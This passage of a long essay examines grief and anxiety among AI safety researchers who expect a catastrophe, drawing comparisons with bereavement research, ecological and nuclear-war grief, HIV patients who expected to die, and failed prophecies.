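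He gets no rest from the subject during Friday's drinks or Saturday's swimming lesson, though both look like leisure. If he stopped reading forecasts in bed, agreed with his colleagues to talk about something else on Fridays and left his phone in the car on Saturdays, he would have 11.5 hours away from the subject instead of 5.5, without giving up any paid work or his half hour on Sunday.

Moving some of the work might also help. Dan spends Tuesday and Wednesday on grim material, then a night alone with more of it. If he planned the budget on Wednesday and wrote the scenario on Thursday, he would alternate more between grim and ordinary work. But his total load would stay the same, so Stroebe and Schut would probably care more about the extra hours off.

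### Bloom's rule against looking away

Bloom would approve of some of these changes and be suspicious of others. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* he rejects trying not to think about the danger, since a person who never thinks about it is hardly better off than one who doesn't believe in it. He blames the danger on people who believe whatever is pleasant and convenient, and he does not want to join them.

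Much of his advice is about how to bear the pain of looking at the danger. He thinks people can tolerate almost any emotion, and that struggling against it makes it worse. He has a phrase tattooed on his left wrist to remind him to make room for painful feelings, though he does not take this to mean accepting the catastrophe. He still enjoys good meals, music and time with his daughter, even if thoughts of doom sometimes spoil them a little. When he stops fighting the feelings, they are more likely to recede for a while.

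All this is compatible with alternation, and Bloom also wants people to sleep, rest and see their friends. He divides good things into those a person "harvests" now and those they "sow" for later, and he thinks people need some harvest to keep working well. He warns against giving up playful thinking done out of curiosity, because it can produce ideas that urgent, goal-directed thinking misses. An evening on a geometry puzzle could give Dan a rest and also help his research.

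The conflict is over deliberate distraction. Suppose Dan puts on a comedy so that he won't think about AI. Stroebe and Schut would probably approve. *The Role of Emotion Regulation and Loss-Related Coping Self-efficacy*, a paper on an internet treatment for grief, suggests that people who can distract and cheer themselves up may find it easier to limit their grieving and turn to other tasks. Bloom has ruled out distracting himself on purpose, but he wouldn't object if Dan watched the same comedy because he found it funny.

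Bloom qualifies the rule. He does not try to keep doom in mind at every moment, and he thinks the best share of time to spend staring at it is somewhere between 0 and 100 per cent. He objects to shifting attention when it makes someone worse at dealing with the real problem. In a footnote, he approves of gratitude journals on this basis, but not of drugs or addictive video games. By this test, the comedy is fine if it lets Dan sleep and do better work on Thursday, whatever his reason for choosing it.

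Bloom expects to think about the possible catastrophe too much rather than too little. He accepts that this will hurt him a bit, and says it may be good for the planet because most people barely think about it at all. That is hard to believe if the extra thinking only makes him tired, because thinking about AI in private will not make other people think about it more.

He also believes that people should work more and play less when their efforts are clearly making progress, and spend more time on hobbies when they aren't. This is a sensible way to divide effort between good and bad times, but the need for rest depends on how much strain someone is under, and a team close to a breakthrough may be under more than usual.

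For people who can think of nothing but doom, Bloom recommends exposure and response prevention, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients face what they fear without performing their usual rituals. One commenter thought Bloom's own approach sounded obsessive. The commenter lists a job, family and doom as three things to care about, and keeps the third contained. They admit that this is compartmentalising and say it helps every day. They still believe in the danger and give it some attention, though Bloom might call their approach looking away.

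### Gretta Duleba on dread

Gretta Duleba was a therapist for years before going to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where many people expect an AI catastrophe. *For every ailment under the sun*, her speech for a Secular Solstice (a non-religious winter gathering), starts from a nursery rhyme. The rhyme's advice is to try to find an ailment's remedy if there is one and, if there is none, to "never mind it".

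The difficult part is sorting what one can control from what one can't. Duleba thinks existential risk is largely outside most people's control, and that people who can't bear this become rigid and anxious, angry at everyone, or depressed. She instead advises people to spend some time in grief, set it aside for other things and come back to it later, which is close to the dual process model. This gives Dan more freedom than Bloom's rule does, because he may set the grief aside on purpose.

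Duleba, a former therapist, has three children, and when she thinks about their lives ending early she can barely breathe. But she can't physically sustain a feeling that intense. It recedes, and she notices that her children are still here. This is one person's experience, and it won't reassure everyone. Felix, who checks the forecasts forty times a day, also feels calmer for ten minutes at a time.

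She also tells her listeners that joy is allowed and that work unrelated to the great problems still counts. Dan can't divide his own job so easily. He can make sure he runs this week's test properly, but he has little control over whether his company acts on the result. Separating the two might at least spare him from lying awake over a decision that somebody else will make.

### How many people keep functioning

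George Bonanno, a psychologist at Columbia University, has shown that many people stay well after a loss. In 2002 he and his colleagues published a study of 205 older Americans who had answered questions about depression before their spouse died and again 6 and 18 months later.

| Course of depression | Bonanno's name for it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low before and after the death | Resilience | 46% |
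| Low before, high at both later interviews | Chronic grief | 16% |
| Low before, high at six months, low again by 18 | Common grief | 11% |
| High before, low afterwards | Depressed-improved | 10% |
| High throughout | Chronic depression | 8% |

The remaining 9 per cent or so fitted none of these patterns. The resilient widows and widowers still missed their partners, and later work on the same people found little sign that they were in denial. In the Danish study of caregivers, about 39 per cent had low grief throughout, so the finding of resilience does not depend on one survey or on measuring depression.

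A different statistical method, the growth mixture model, gave higher figures. It sorts people into groups whose scores follow similar curves over time. When Bonanno's team applied it to a larger sample from the same American survey in 2012, the resilient share rose from 46 to 66 per cent. In 2018, Isaac Galatzer-Levy, Bonanno and a colleague reviewed 54 studies of bereavement, injury, disaster and other adverse events, and found that about two thirds of people were resilient on average.

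Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar argued in 2016 that the method inflates these figures. Researchers have to decide in advance how much people in the same group may differ, and many had assumed that every group was equally varied and that its members all changed at the same rate. But people who take a loss badly probably differ from each other much more than people who stay well. Treating the two groups as equally varied makes the stable group too broad, so it includes people whose lives did get somewhat worse. When Infurna and Luthar relaxed the assumptions in German survey data, the resilient share fell sharply. Bonanno and Galatzer-Levy disputed their choice of model and maintained that resilience was still common.

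How resilient bereaved people appear also depends on what researchers measure. In 2017 Infurna and Luthar followed 421 Australians who had lost a spouse. On life satisfaction alone, 66 per cent were resilient, but only 8 per cent were resilient on all five measures, which also covered good and bad moods, general health and physical functioning. Most people keep going in some respects while struggling in others.

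A manager in AI safety can reasonably expect many grieving employees to keep working, and shouldn't take tears as a sign that someone can't do the job. But the manager shouldn't tell the team that two thirds of them will be fine, because nobody has counted how many people like Dan follow each grief trajectory. The widows in Bonanno's study were mostly retired and had already lost their husbands, whereas Dan's loss is still ahead of him and comes up at every meeting.

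Bonanno later emphasized flexibility over any one way of coping. *Meaning and coping orientation of bereaved parents* describes his and Charles Burton's proposal that people do best when they adapt how they handle emotion to the situation, and links it to the dual process model. Dan may need to keep his feelings in check during a safety review and let them out with his wife that evening. A colleague who can do only one of these will probably have a harder time.

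### Grief, concentration and performance

Mourners often say that they can't concentrate, and the best evidence suggests that this depends on how severe the grief is. In a 2015 study of 5,501 older people in Rotterdam, the 155 with complicated grief did worse than people who were not grieving on tests of mental speed and word fluency, but the 615 with ordinary grief did not. The tests were short, however, and someone who does well on them can still have trouble following a long proof or noticing a mistake in code after hours of work.

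Economists have studied how bereavement affects work. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues used Danish registers to study companies whose chief executive had lost a close relative. Profitability fell by about a fifth in the two years after the death of a child, fell less after the death of a spouse, and did not fall after the death of a mother-in-law. Gerard van den Berg and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish parents who lost a child earned less for years afterwards. Neither study can separate the effects of poor concentration from those of time off, illness or a change in what people want from their jobs.

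These parents had buried a child, and Dan's son is well, so his work should suffer much less than theirs. But he works among constant reminders. About half of the people in Greenberg's survey reported at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, but they were describing the effect of all their difficulties combined.

A bleak forecast might harm someone's work even without grief. Bloom recalls a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that most people can't work hard on a plan they feel has less than a 70 per cent chance of success. If so, Carla, who thinks humanity has a 5 per cent chance of surviving, will struggle to work towards that goal however calm she is. Bloom suspects that some people in her position cope by secretly believing in better odds, which he considers self-deception. He sees more promise in aiming for something smaller and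 achievable. Carla may well have a 70 per cent chance of finishing her experiment this month, for example.

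## Evidence from people who expect climate or nuclear catastrophe

Carla can run experiments that might help prevent the loss she expects, whereas the wife of a man with terminal cancer can usually do nothing to save him. People who expect a climate or nuclear catastrophe are more like Carla in this respect. They also resemble her in expecting a loss that would affect everyone and that other people are causing, and in not knowing whether the worst of it will come.

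Some of them have put the odds of catastrophe close to Ben's. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of how people, mostly Americans, reacted to the danger. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and those surveyed in Chicago at one in two. By the early 1980s, about 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

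People who expect climate or nuclear catastrophe are a better match for people who fear AI than hospice families are, but researchers have mostly asked them about worry and anxiety, and seldom about grief.

### Ecological grief

Ashlee Cunsolo and Neville Ellis defined ecological grief in a 2018 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. Comtesse, Ertl and colleagues (2021), in *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change*, quote their definition, "the grief felt in relation to experienced or anticipated ecological losses", and list the kinds of loss that can cause it:

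- physical losses, such as a melted glacier or an extinct species;
- the loss of knowledge about the environment, and of the identity that people had built on it;
- future losses that people anticipate, whether of species, landscapes or ways of life.

Before writing *Hope and mourning in the Anthropocene* (2018), Cunsolo had worked with Inuit in Labrador, where melting sea ice kept people from hunting and from visiting places that mattered to them, and Ellis with farmers in Western Australia, where drought let the wind carry off their soil. They quote a respected Inuit hunter who was hurt that he would not be able to show his grandchildren how his people used to do things. He kept the feeling to himself, which fits Cunsolo's description of such mourning as disenfranchised grief (Undark, *It's Time to Talk About Ecological Grief*, 2019).

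Anticipated losses are the most relevant category for AI, but the evidence of grief over them is thinner. One of the Australian farmers told Ellis that losing the family farm would be like a death, and perhaps sadder than losing a person. The farmer still had the farm and said there *would* be a grieving process if it were lost, so the farmer was predicting grief rather than reporting it.

Comtesse and colleagues doubt that the category belongs in the definition. They expect people to respond to future losses mainly with anxiety, and would keep the term "ecological grief" for losses that have already happened. A future event can still trigger ecological grief by making someone aware of a present loss, as when a father realises he will never teach his children to ski on the mountain where he learned, because the snow has gone. By this standard, most of what Ben feels about his healthy daughter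 counts as anxiety.

This resembles the sceptic's argument that grief needs a past event, and the Huntington's example is a problem for it too. Comtesse and colleagues were also proposing a way to classify the terms, and had no data showing that people who expect a loss feel anxious rather than bereft.

Ecological grief also depends heavily on place. Fernandez Velasco and Richardson (2025), in *Ecological grief as a shared emotion*, argue that people characteristically share it as members of a group, because they built their habits and identity around a common place. The people of a fishing village can grieve together over a bay that has lost its fish, whereas AI safety researchers have no such place to mourn.

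### Measuring grief and anxiety about the climate

Researchers can now measure ecological grief with a short questionnaire, the EGriQ-6. According to *Exploring the relationships between eco-anxiety, eco-guilt, eco-grief, and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of Dutch and German adults, people rate six statements from 1 to 4, for a total between 6 and 24. One statement is about feeling sad at no longer seeing many of the plants and animals they used to see often. It concerns a loss people have already noticed, so it has no obvious equivalent for AI. The answers were fairly consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.81), but this doesn't show that the questionnaire measures grief in particular, because answers to six statements about general gloom might be just as consistent.

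Very few studies have used such measures. Rana, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the relationship of eco-emotions*, looked for research on every kind of emotion about the environment in young adults. They included 59 studies but had enough evidence to combine results only for anxiety. Nobody yet knows precisely how far ecological grief overlaps with climate anxiety or with depression.

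Climate anxiety overlaps only modestly with other distress. Rana and colleagues found that it correlated 0.29 with depression, 0.34 with general anxiety and 0.30 with stress, so it shared roughly a tenth of its variation with each. That is far less than the overlap between grief and depression in the Greek cancer patients. *A meta-analysis on the relationship between climate anxiety and wellbeing* (Gago, Sargisson and Milfont, 2024) combined 25 studies and found that people with more climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing, with a correlation of about −0.30.

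A larger analysis by Clara Kühner's team at Leipzig covered 94 studies and about 170,000 people in 27 countries. *What is 'climate anxiety'?* (Dunne, 2025) reports that the team found climate anxiety to be distinct from general anxiety, because it still predicted outcomes such as climate action after they controlled for general anxiety. Kühner calls climate anxiety a healthy reaction to a real threat, but thinks people need help if it disturbs their sleep or daily life.

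Scales that measure climate anxiety may make it look more harmful than it is. People filling out one widely used scale say whether thinking about climate change makes it difficult to concentrate. Someone who can't concentrate will score high on both that scale and a depression questionnaire, even if ordinary worry about the climate does no harm. Newer scales score anger, sadness, anxiety and impairment separately, but sadness about the climate is not always grief.

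### Worry, hopelessness and action

Many people hope that painful feelings about a catastrophe will motivate action to prevent it. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) combined 20 studies with 34,206 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between anxiety and action. If scores follow bell curves, about 58 per cent of people with above-average anxiety also do more than average for the environment, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The correlation was higher for public action such as activism (0.36) than for private habits such as recycling (0.22), and higher among adults (0.30) than adolescents (0.18).

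The results varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one group. The team estimated that the true correlation in a new study would probably lie between −0.22 and 0.61, so in some settings the most anxious people may take less action than others. Most such research also can't show whether anxiety leads to action or campaigning makes people more anxious.

Part of the variation may come from mixing worry with hopelessness. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) measured them separately in two samples of German adults (339 and 313 people). People who worried more did more for the environment and were no less happy. People who felt more hopeless were less happy and less satisfied with life, but did no more or less for the environment. If the same is true of AI, a manager should be more concerned about a researcher who has lost hope than about one who worries.

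Other findings link worry to harm. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a year-long study in New Zealand in which people who were more concerned about climate change at the start had a larger increase in distress. In a survey of people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 45 per cent said that worry about the climate harmed their daily functioning. These findings may differ from Saalwirth's because the studies counted hopeless people among the worried, or because worry does harm too slowly for Saalwirth's single questionnaire to show it.

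It is also unclear whether believing that one can help reduces anxiety. *Climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, a 2026 review, found three studies in which young people with more hope or a stronger sense of agency were more anxious, and two in which those who were pessimistic or felt less effective were more anxious. Both results seem plausible, since people who can help may have more to be anxious about during a crisis, while people who can't may feel worse afterwards.

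### A year with young activists

Thompson, Curtin and colleagues (2026), in *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action*, followed 151 environmental activists and volunteers in the UK and 90 other young people, all aged 16 to 35. Participants were surveyed at the start, after six months and after a year, but only 127 of the 241 completed the last survey.

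At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the others, but thoughts about climate change interfered more with their sleep, work and relationships. The table shows how they compared with the others later, adjusted for everyone's starting scores. Each row has its own scale, so a bigger number in one row doesn't mean a bigger effect.

| Measure | Activists and volunteers at 6 months | At 12 months |
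|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 points higher | 2.2 points higher |
| General distress (depression and anxiety) | 3.7 points lower | No clear difference |
| Feeling connected to other people | 6.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Hope about the climate | 11.1 points higher | No clear difference |
| Distress about the climate | 5.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Disruption of daily life by thoughts about the climate | No clear difference | 5.5 points lower |

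At six months, these people had less depression and ordinary anxiety, but their sadness, anger and anxiety about the climate had all increased. This is some evidence that distress about a catastrophe is different from depression and ordinary anxiety. Over the next six months their distress about the climate eased, and by the end it disrupted their lives less than it did other people's.

The study doesn't show that becoming an activist causes these effects, because participants weren't randomly assigned to activism and the groups differed in income and ethnicity. The activists and volunteers were also already involved when the study began, so the shock of starting can't explain their difficult period at six months. Something else that happened to them in 2024 may explain it.

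The researchers found that people who felt more connected and hopeful at six months tended to be more distressed about the climate at twelve. This is nearly the reverse of a common explanation for the benefits of activism, that company and hope relieve distress. Feeling connected did go with higher wellbeing, but it explained only about 13 per cent of the activists' advantage in wellbeing. Friends who share a fear may make life better without reducing the fear.

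One activist who kept a journal for the study described putting as much energy as possible into the crisis and then disconnecting from it completely. This closely resembles the alternation in the dual process model, but only two activists or volunteers kept journals.

### Climate scientists

Climate scientists have to measure the danger as part of their job, much as Dan has to read his transcripts, while activists can choose how much to read about it. The 2026 editorial *Climate change anxiety* suggests that working closely on the problem and being a parent, both of which apply to Dan, may each intensify distress.

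Kühner's team found more climate anxiety in people who regularly deal with information about climate change, including scientists, journalists and teachers. But *Climate change knowledge is associated with greater worry but less anxiety* found that people who knew more were more worried and less anxious. It measured anxiety partly by trouble concentrating and getting work done. Perhaps people who understand a danger well can worry about it and still function, while a constant stream of news makes them anxious. It is also possible that people who become too anxious to function stop learning about the danger. If the first explanation is right, Felix would benefit from reading one long paper a week instead of checking forecasts forty times a day.

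Scientists' anxiety about the climate also partly overlaps with their general anxiety. In a survey of Chilean academics who study climate change, *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community* found a correlation of 0.47 between the two, somewhat higher than Rana and colleagues found in their review of research on young adults.

For *Keeping the heart a long way from the brain* (2017), the geographers Lesley Head and Theresa Harada interviewed Australian climate scientists about how they managed their feelings. The scientists pushed painful emotions away, made jokes, switched off from work and stressed that they were dispassionate. They did so because scientists are expected to be detached, because people who denied climate change were quick to attack them, and because they wanted to protect themselves and their families.

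Head and Harada concluded that suppressing or denying these emotions helped the scientists persevere, but they also suggested that people need to acknowledge and discuss anxiety, fear and loss about the climate. The recommendation doesn't follow from the finding, since the scientists seem to have kept going partly by not discussing these feelings. It may still be good advice, because suppression could cause harm that appears only later. Interviews also can't show whether the scientists would have persevered just as well if they had talked more.

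These scientists studied the melting ice all day and avoided only their feelings about it. Bloom would probably disapprove, given his rule against looking away, but avoiding those feelings may be reasonable during working hours. A safety researcher who jokes about extinction in a meeting may be doing the same, and a colleague shouldn't assume that the joke shows indifference.

### Psychic numbing and the nuclear surveys

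The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in the 1960s. Many told him that they had stopped feeling anything soon after the explosion, although they could see what was around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing and later argued that people everywhere had gone numb in a milder way to the threat of nuclear war. If they let themselves feel the threat, they would find it hard to carry on as usual.

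In the surveys that Fiske reviewed, Americans thought a nuclear war was quite possible and expected that it would destroy everything and kill them if it happened. Yet most seldom worried about it. About 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but almost no one wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

Fiske was not convinced that the average American was numb to the threat of nuclear war. She compared the average American to a friend with cancer who had a one-in-three chance of dying from it, believed she could not change the odds and rarely thought about them. Some people called the friend brave, and others said she was in denial. Fiske's explanation was that most people didn't think they could prevent a war, and they may have been right. She also warned frightened researchers not to assume that everyone else must secretly be frightened too.

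Numbing is difficult to test because its supporters can treat both fear and the absence of fear as evidence for it. Someone who appears calm may be numb or may actually be calm. A study of appraisal and coping, *The possibility of nuclear war*, found that people who distanced themselves from the threat were less distressed, as Lifton would expect. But people who tried to escape or avoid it were more distressed, so avoidance did not reliably deaden their feelings.

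The people who campaigned against nuclear weapons differed from the rest mainly in that they thought about nuclear war often, which in these studies meant several minutes a day, and believed that citizens could help prevent it. In some studies, they were also more worried and angry but less hopeless. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought that a war was likely and that nobody could prevent it, but that they could survive it. They reported little worry.

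Several minutes a day is far less than the 22.5 hours a week that Dan spends with the loss in mind. The nuclear surveys are therefore better evidence of how people become involved than of what happens to those who do nothing else.

Surveys from the same period fit Saalwirth's distinction between worry and hopelessness. Powell reports that Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman analysed the answers of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984 and found that "nuclear anxiety" consisted of concern about the danger and despair, which followed different patterns. A researcher who combined the two into one score would learn little about either, and the same would be true in a survey on AI.

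In November 1983 millions of people watched *The Day After*, an American television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its aftermath. Dozens of studies found that after it aired, people thought about nuclear war more and expected its aftermath to be worse than they had before. Some were more worried or hopeless. They did not change their views on weapons policy or feel more able to influence it, and most of those who contacted campaign groups wanted information. Within several weeks they were thinking about nuclear war no more than before the broadcast.

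### Joanna Macy's despair work

Joanna Macy, an American Buddhist scholar and activist, thought people needed to do more than picture the catastrophe. From the late 1970s she and others ran workshops in which people spoke and wept about what they feared for the world. The workshops combined counselling methods with ritual, myth and laughter. She published a handbook for facilitators, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age*, in 1983. Work That Reconnects' *From Despair to Empowerment* reports that many thousands of people took part and that the workshops spread to Europe, Australia and Japan.

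Macy believed that people who seem apathetic about the end of the world are overwhelmed by it. Schroering's *Joanna Macy* explains her view that feigning disinterest is easier than facing such enormous problems, but that admitting the frightening possibilities can lead people to act. People who grieve together also discover how much they care and that others care too. Joanna Macy's website says the work fosters the "desire and ability" to help heal the world and has given countless thousands of people the courage to act.

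Macy later applied the same methods to climate change. Mongabay's *Joanna Macy, author and teacher who turned despair into connection and agency* (2025) describes her idea of hope as a practice based on relationships, not on optimism about the outcome. This kind of hope is possible even for Carla, who has little optimism.

No published trial seems to have tested whether the workshops lead people to act, though an old evaluation may exist. The large number of satisfied participants is weak evidence of such an effect, because the workshops spread mainly among activists, who might have kept campaigning anyway.

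Indirect evidence gives the claim little support. If suppressed grief were the main thing holding people back, the climate scientists who suppressed theirs should have struggled to keep working, but Head and Harada found that suppressing it helped them. Fiske's review suggests that inactive people didn't believe they could make a difference. Wortman and Boerner's doubts about working through grief also count against the claim. None of this rules out a benefit for some people. Raymond Arnold felt much lighter after sitting by a fire with friends, a smaller and quieter version of what Macy did.

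Ellis and Cunsolo have a similar hope for ecological grief. They compare it to grief for a person, which can show mourners what matters to them, and think that people may need to be open to the pain to prevent further losses. This too is a conjecture, since grief may show people what they value and still leave them without the energy to act.

A workshop gives people company, attention and a day away from work as well as a chance to grieve, and any of these could help. To isolate the effect of grieving, researchers could recruit AI safety workers who want such a workshop and randomly assign half of them to grieve together and half to spend the same hours in equally friendly groups, planning what to do next. If Macy is right, the people who grieved should not only feel better right after the workshop but also get more done than the others over the following six months.

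### Where the comparisons fail

Climate losses are already visible, and most are partial. An Australian farmer can watch the soil blow away, and a hunter in Labrador who can't cross the ice this year may still hunt somewhere else. They can grieve for what they have lost while trying to save the rest. If AI caused a sudden extinction, there would be no earlier stage when only some people had died and the survivors could see where things were going.

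An AI catastrophe in which people survived but lost control would be more like climate change. A man in Rigolet, an Inuit community in Labrador, told Cunsolo that if you lose your way of life to circumstances beyond your control, you "lose control over your life". He still had his home and neighbours. People under a permanent AI government might say much the same, and studies of ecological grief would then be a better guide than studies of dying patients.

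Nuclear war is a closer comparison for extinction than climate change, since it could kill most people in a country within days. But people who feared it in the 1980s knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and could read what the survivors remembered. Those survivors had talked almost entirely about human suffering, but Americans mostly described a future war in general terms, as ruin and barren land, and said less about the dead.

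People who fear an AI catastrophe can read only scenarios, like the one Dan writes on Wednesdays, because there are no survivors' accounts. These scenarios often describe how people lose control in more detail than they describe what living through it would be like.

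## What happens to people who grieve when the loss does not come

Near the end of his 1944 paper, Lindemann mentions a soldier just back from the front who complained that his wife no longer loved him and wanted a divorce at once. Lindemann concluded that she had already grieved for him so effectively that the couple would have to rebuild their relationship. He warned that early grief could do harm if the expected death did not happen.

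Later writers have made Lindemann's case sound firmer than it is. *Anticipatory Burden in Adult-Child Caregivers*, for example, describes a wife who turned her husband away because she had not expected him to survive and had given up on the marriage. In the authorised Hungarian translation of Lindemann's paper, *Az akut gyász tünettana és kezelése*, the story is a single sentence reporting the husband's complaint. Lindemann doesn't report speaking to the wife or say what became of the couple. He writes that many observations point to the danger, but describes only this one. His 101 subjects included relatives of soldiers, but he doesn't say how many.

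The wife may have had other reasons for wanting a divorce. She may have married in a hurry before he left, met someone else, or found that combat had changed him. American divorces rose to a record in 1946, when most servicemen were home, but other causes can explain the rise without early grief. To show that early grief played a part, researchers would have had to compare wives who grieved during the war with wives who didn't, and see whose marriages lasted.

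### Withdrawing from someone who is still alive

Lindemann's theory made this kind of detachment look almost inevitable. He thought grieving partly meant breaking the tie to the dead person and forming new relationships, so a wife who finished grieving before her husband died would no longer be attached to him. If mourners can stay attached to the dead, as Worden later came to think, a wife can presumably grieve for a living husband and stay close to him.

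Clinicians have worried about the effects of anticipatory grief. Sidney Zisook and colleagues suggested in 2000 that some caregivers withdraw emotionally, behave as if the patient were already gone, and feel guilty afterwards. But in a 1997 study of women with terminally ill husbands, Diane Kramer found that accepting the coming separation and remaining close were independent of each other, so a wife could do both. In another study, widows had stayed involved with their husbands until they died and could mourn only afterwards.

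*Breaking Up and a New Beginning*, an interview study of people whose partners had moved into nursing homes, describes spouses who grieved over living apart. They still loved their partners, kept visiting them, and went on dreaming that they would come home. One, after 60 years together, found it hard to leave at the end of each visit.

None of this research follows families in which the patient recovered, and the Danish team left out caregivers whose relative outlived the follow-up. So nobody knows how often early grief damages a relationship when the patient survives.

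Ben, who fears for his four-year-old daughter, can take some comfort from the studies of wives. He can cry about her future and still read to her every night. It would be more worrying if he started avoiding her because being with her hurts. If the catastrophe never comes, she will be grown up in 15 years, and he won't be able to get back the time with her that he missed.

### People with HIV who expected to die

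Some people have prepared for their own deaths and then lived, which is closer to what Ben and Carla would go through if they turned out to be wrong. The largest such group had HIV. Until the mid-1990s, most people who developed AIDS died within a few years, and many planned for that by giving up careers, spending their savings, and running up debts they didn't expect to have to repay.

In 1996 doctors began to prescribe new combinations of drugs that stopped the virus from multiplying, and the American death rate from HIV fell by almost half in a year. Some patients who had been close to death were soon well enough to work. People called their situation the Lazarus syndrome, after the man whom Jesus raises from the dead in the Gospel of John. (Doctors also use the name for a heart that restarts after resuscitation has failed, which is unrelated.)

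Survival brought financial trouble for some of them. Many people with AIDS had sold their life insurance to investors, who paid part of its value at once and collected the full sum when the seller died. A man might have sold a $100,000 policy for $60,000 and spent the money on a last trip. If he survived, he could then have no money and nothing to leave to his partner. One company, Dignity Partners, stopped buying policies from people with AIDS in July 1996 because patients were living longer.

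Going back to work was risky too. An American on disability benefits could lose both the income and the health insurance by taking a job, and the drugs cost more than $10,000 a year. He also had to explain to an employer what he had been doing for the past five years, and he didn't know how long the drugs would keep working.

Dale Brashers and colleagues held focus groups with people living with HIV or AIDS and published the results in 1999 under the title *"In an important way, I did die"*. Participants talked about having to renegotiate their hopes for the future, their social roles and identities, their relationships and the quality of their lives. Relationships might suffer, for example, if a couple who had organised everything around one partner's death had to decide whether they wanted another 30 years together.

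A focus group can show what kinds of trouble people have, but not how common they are or whether preparing for death caused them. These people had often seen many friends die, lived with stigma and side effects, and been too ill to work, which could have caused trouble whether or not they expected to die. To isolate the effect of expecting to die, researchers would have needed to compare patients who had prepared for death with equally sick patients who hadn't.

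Ben is healthy and has a job, so he would avoid much of this. The financial part applies to him most, because people still owe their debts even if they did not expect to live to pay them. The patients' forecast was reasonable until a discovery changed the odds, and something similar could happen to someone who now thinks nobody will solve the alignment problem in time.

### Groups whose prophecies failed

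People who doubt the danger from AI sometimes compare those who fear it to members of doomsday cults. They may be thinking of a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers and pretended to believe.

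*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the prophecy's failure made the group more fervent. Martin said she had received a message that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood, and people who had shunned publicity began trying to win converts. The book helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People who have given up a great deal for a belief, and have the support of fellow believers, may find it easier to recruit others than to admit they were wrong.

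Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that most of this is false. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before the date. They sent her messages to flying saucer enthusiasts, had a letter printed in a magazine, and tried hard to convert teenage visitors. When a salesman of cemetery plots called in early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to him. *When Prophecy Fails* treats this as part of a quiet period, but uses much the same treatment of an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate the group's new enthusiasm for converts.

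The psychologists also influenced what they were observing. The group believed that Riecken had a special spiritual rank, and he played along. On the night the saucers failed to appear, Riecken told Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, that he was losing his faith. Laughead replied with a speech that Riecken took as confirmation of the theory: "I've given up just about everything. I've cut every bridge." Martin wrote the message about the light only after Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Kelly, Martin soon recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting stopped.

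Research on other groups mostly does not support the book. A 1962 study of Pentecostals found no burst of recruiting after the disaster they predicted didn't happen. A Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their predicted dates passed. An influential 1999 review still concluded that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are much easier to find than groups that have disappeared, which makes survival look more common than it is.

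Not everyone believes his arguments overturn the study, according to a passage from the news site The Debrief quoted by the blog SocraticGadfly (2025). Martin went on to a long career of relaying messages from higher beings, so she could abandon one prophecy without giving up the beliefs behind it. But the study is still poor evidence about how believers react, because its observers helped to produce the behaviour they had predicted.

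It is even poorer evidence about AI safety researchers. Martin's followers expected to be rescued, so they lost something they had hoped for when nothing happened, whereas Ben would be delighted. Martin also gave a date and claimed it came from aliens. Ben gives a probability, based on arguments his critics can read, and new evidence can change it. He also works with people whose estimates differ widely from his.

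Someone who has left a career, lost friends and built a reputation on a forecast could still find it hard to lower their estimate of the risk, because they have reasons to go on believing the forecast, as Laughead did. A sceptic who has spent ten years telling audiences that AI is harmless also has reasons not to change their mind.

### Valentine's proposal for 2028

In mid-2025 Michael Smith, who writes as Valentine, proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that people on LessWrong should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt much the same as when he was writing. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. Smith had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and he says on his profile that he once used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive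 drug".

Valentine thinks the danger is real but suspects that people exaggerate it. He compares the way people talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but is a loop. He suggests that some people may be projecting emotional pain from very early in life onto the world, and that alarming one another is a way of getting a response to that pain. He also argues, independently of this theory, that frightening everyone makes sense in a burning house, but that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, it will leave them exhausted as well as trapped.

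Several readers objected to the theory about early pain. One thought it came too close to explaining why people are wrong before showing that they are. Valentine replied that he was not committed to that mechanism and wanted a way to check whether belief in doom was spreading because it was true or because it was gripping.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected to the date. Most people he knew who expected transformative AI fairly soon thought it would most likely arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would refute very little. Another reader pointed out that a delay is almost no evidence of how dangerous superintelligence will be once it exists. Valentine accepted that choosing a shared date was much harder than he had thought.

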